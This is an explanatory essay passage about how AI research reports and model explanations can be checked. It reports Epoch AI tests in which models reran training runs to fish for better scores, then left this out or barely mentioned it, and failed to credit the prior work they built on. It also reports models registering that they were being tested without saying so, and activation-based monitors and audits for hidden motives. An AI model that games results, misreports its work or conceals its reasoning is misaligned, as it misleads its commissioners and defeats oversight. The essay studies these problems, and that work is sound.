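*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a method for improving a trained AI model. It compared their methods with a human-designed one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for its slower training. Fable's method did not improve performance.

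Their write-ups suggested much more success. When progress stalled, both models reran nearly identical training runs so that some would score better by chance. If chance typically moves a score by about one point either way, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score, on average, about 1.5 points above the method's true level. A report that gives only the best score can therefore show an improvement even if every number in it is correct.

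Fable wrote in its working transcript that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with better scores. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on. Owen and Bye observe that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. They resemble Gardner's Gettysburg photograph, which accurately showed a dead soldier but left out that the photographers had moved him.

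Epoch's researchers found the problem because they had the transcripts, the code and the results of the runs. A reader with only the final report could not easily have found it. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a method based on the published method, which was probably in its training data. Its report didn't mention the original, but the records showed that it had searched the starting code for the method's initials.

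The transcripts include written reasoning, which the hint studies give reason to treat with caution. But the transcripts also record which commands the model ran, and a log of 20 training runs is good evidence that there were 20 runs, whatever the model wrote about them. Anyone who commissions AI research would benefit from asking for the full log of runs before reading the conclusions.

Expert reviewers are the other main safeguard. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. These reviewers had already worked on the same questions, so they were unusually able to see what was missing. They may also have preferred their own approach.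 Two papers are too few to show how often such reviews would catch an overstated result.

### Reading the model's internal activity

When the Los Angeles Times exposed Brian Walski's composite photograph, it printed the two originals beside it. An AI's explanation isn't an altered version of a truer one, so readers have no original to compare it with. They can only check it against independent evidence of how the AI reached its answer, such as the planted hint or the log of training runs.

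Interpretability researchers look for a third, in the calculations inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. These contain information about what the model is doing, but people can't read them directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning activations into sentences:

1. One copy of the model takes an activation and writes a description of it.
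2. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

If the second copy can rebuild the numbers from the words, the words must contain much of the same information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports reconstruction scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

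The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were connected to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it would rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change back into numbers and added those numbers to the model's activations. About half the time, the couplet's ending changed as they intended. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because the researchers intervened and saw an effect.

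Anthropic has used the method to look for what is missing from a chain of thought. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, 16% of the descriptions showed signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, although its written reasoning never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

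Nobody can check those percentages directly, because nobody can directly observe what the model has registered about its situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them indirectly. The signs appeared more often in tests than in real use, as one would expect, and became rarer when the researchers made the test scenarios more realistic. These checks support the general finding but can't establish that 16% is correct.

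The descriptions can also be wrong. One description of the rhyming prompt referred to a phrase about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contained no such phrase. Readers can catch an invented phrase by checking the prompt, but they have no text against which to check a claim about the model's hidden reasoning. Training doesn't solve this problem because it rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description. In principle, the two copies could exchange information through wording that misleads a human reader. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods before relying on them.

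In one trial, investigators tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% without it. Because most attempts still failed with the tool, an investigator who found nothing would have had little reason to conclude that the model had no hidden motive.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from explaining whole networks to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

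These tools are independent of what the model writes, but not of the company that made the model. Anthropic can inspect the activations of its own models but most users can't, just as news agencies couldn't inspect the original of the Princess of Wales's photograph. Anthropic has released the code and versions of the tools for several open models, so outsiders can at least test the method on those.

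The loan applicant can challenge the bank's explanation without seeing the model's activations. The bank, or a regulator with access to the software, can resubmit her application, changing only the postcode. If the recommendation changes, her postcode mattered, whatever the explanation said. If it stays the same, some other detail may still have been decisive, but the examiner can only test for details they think of.
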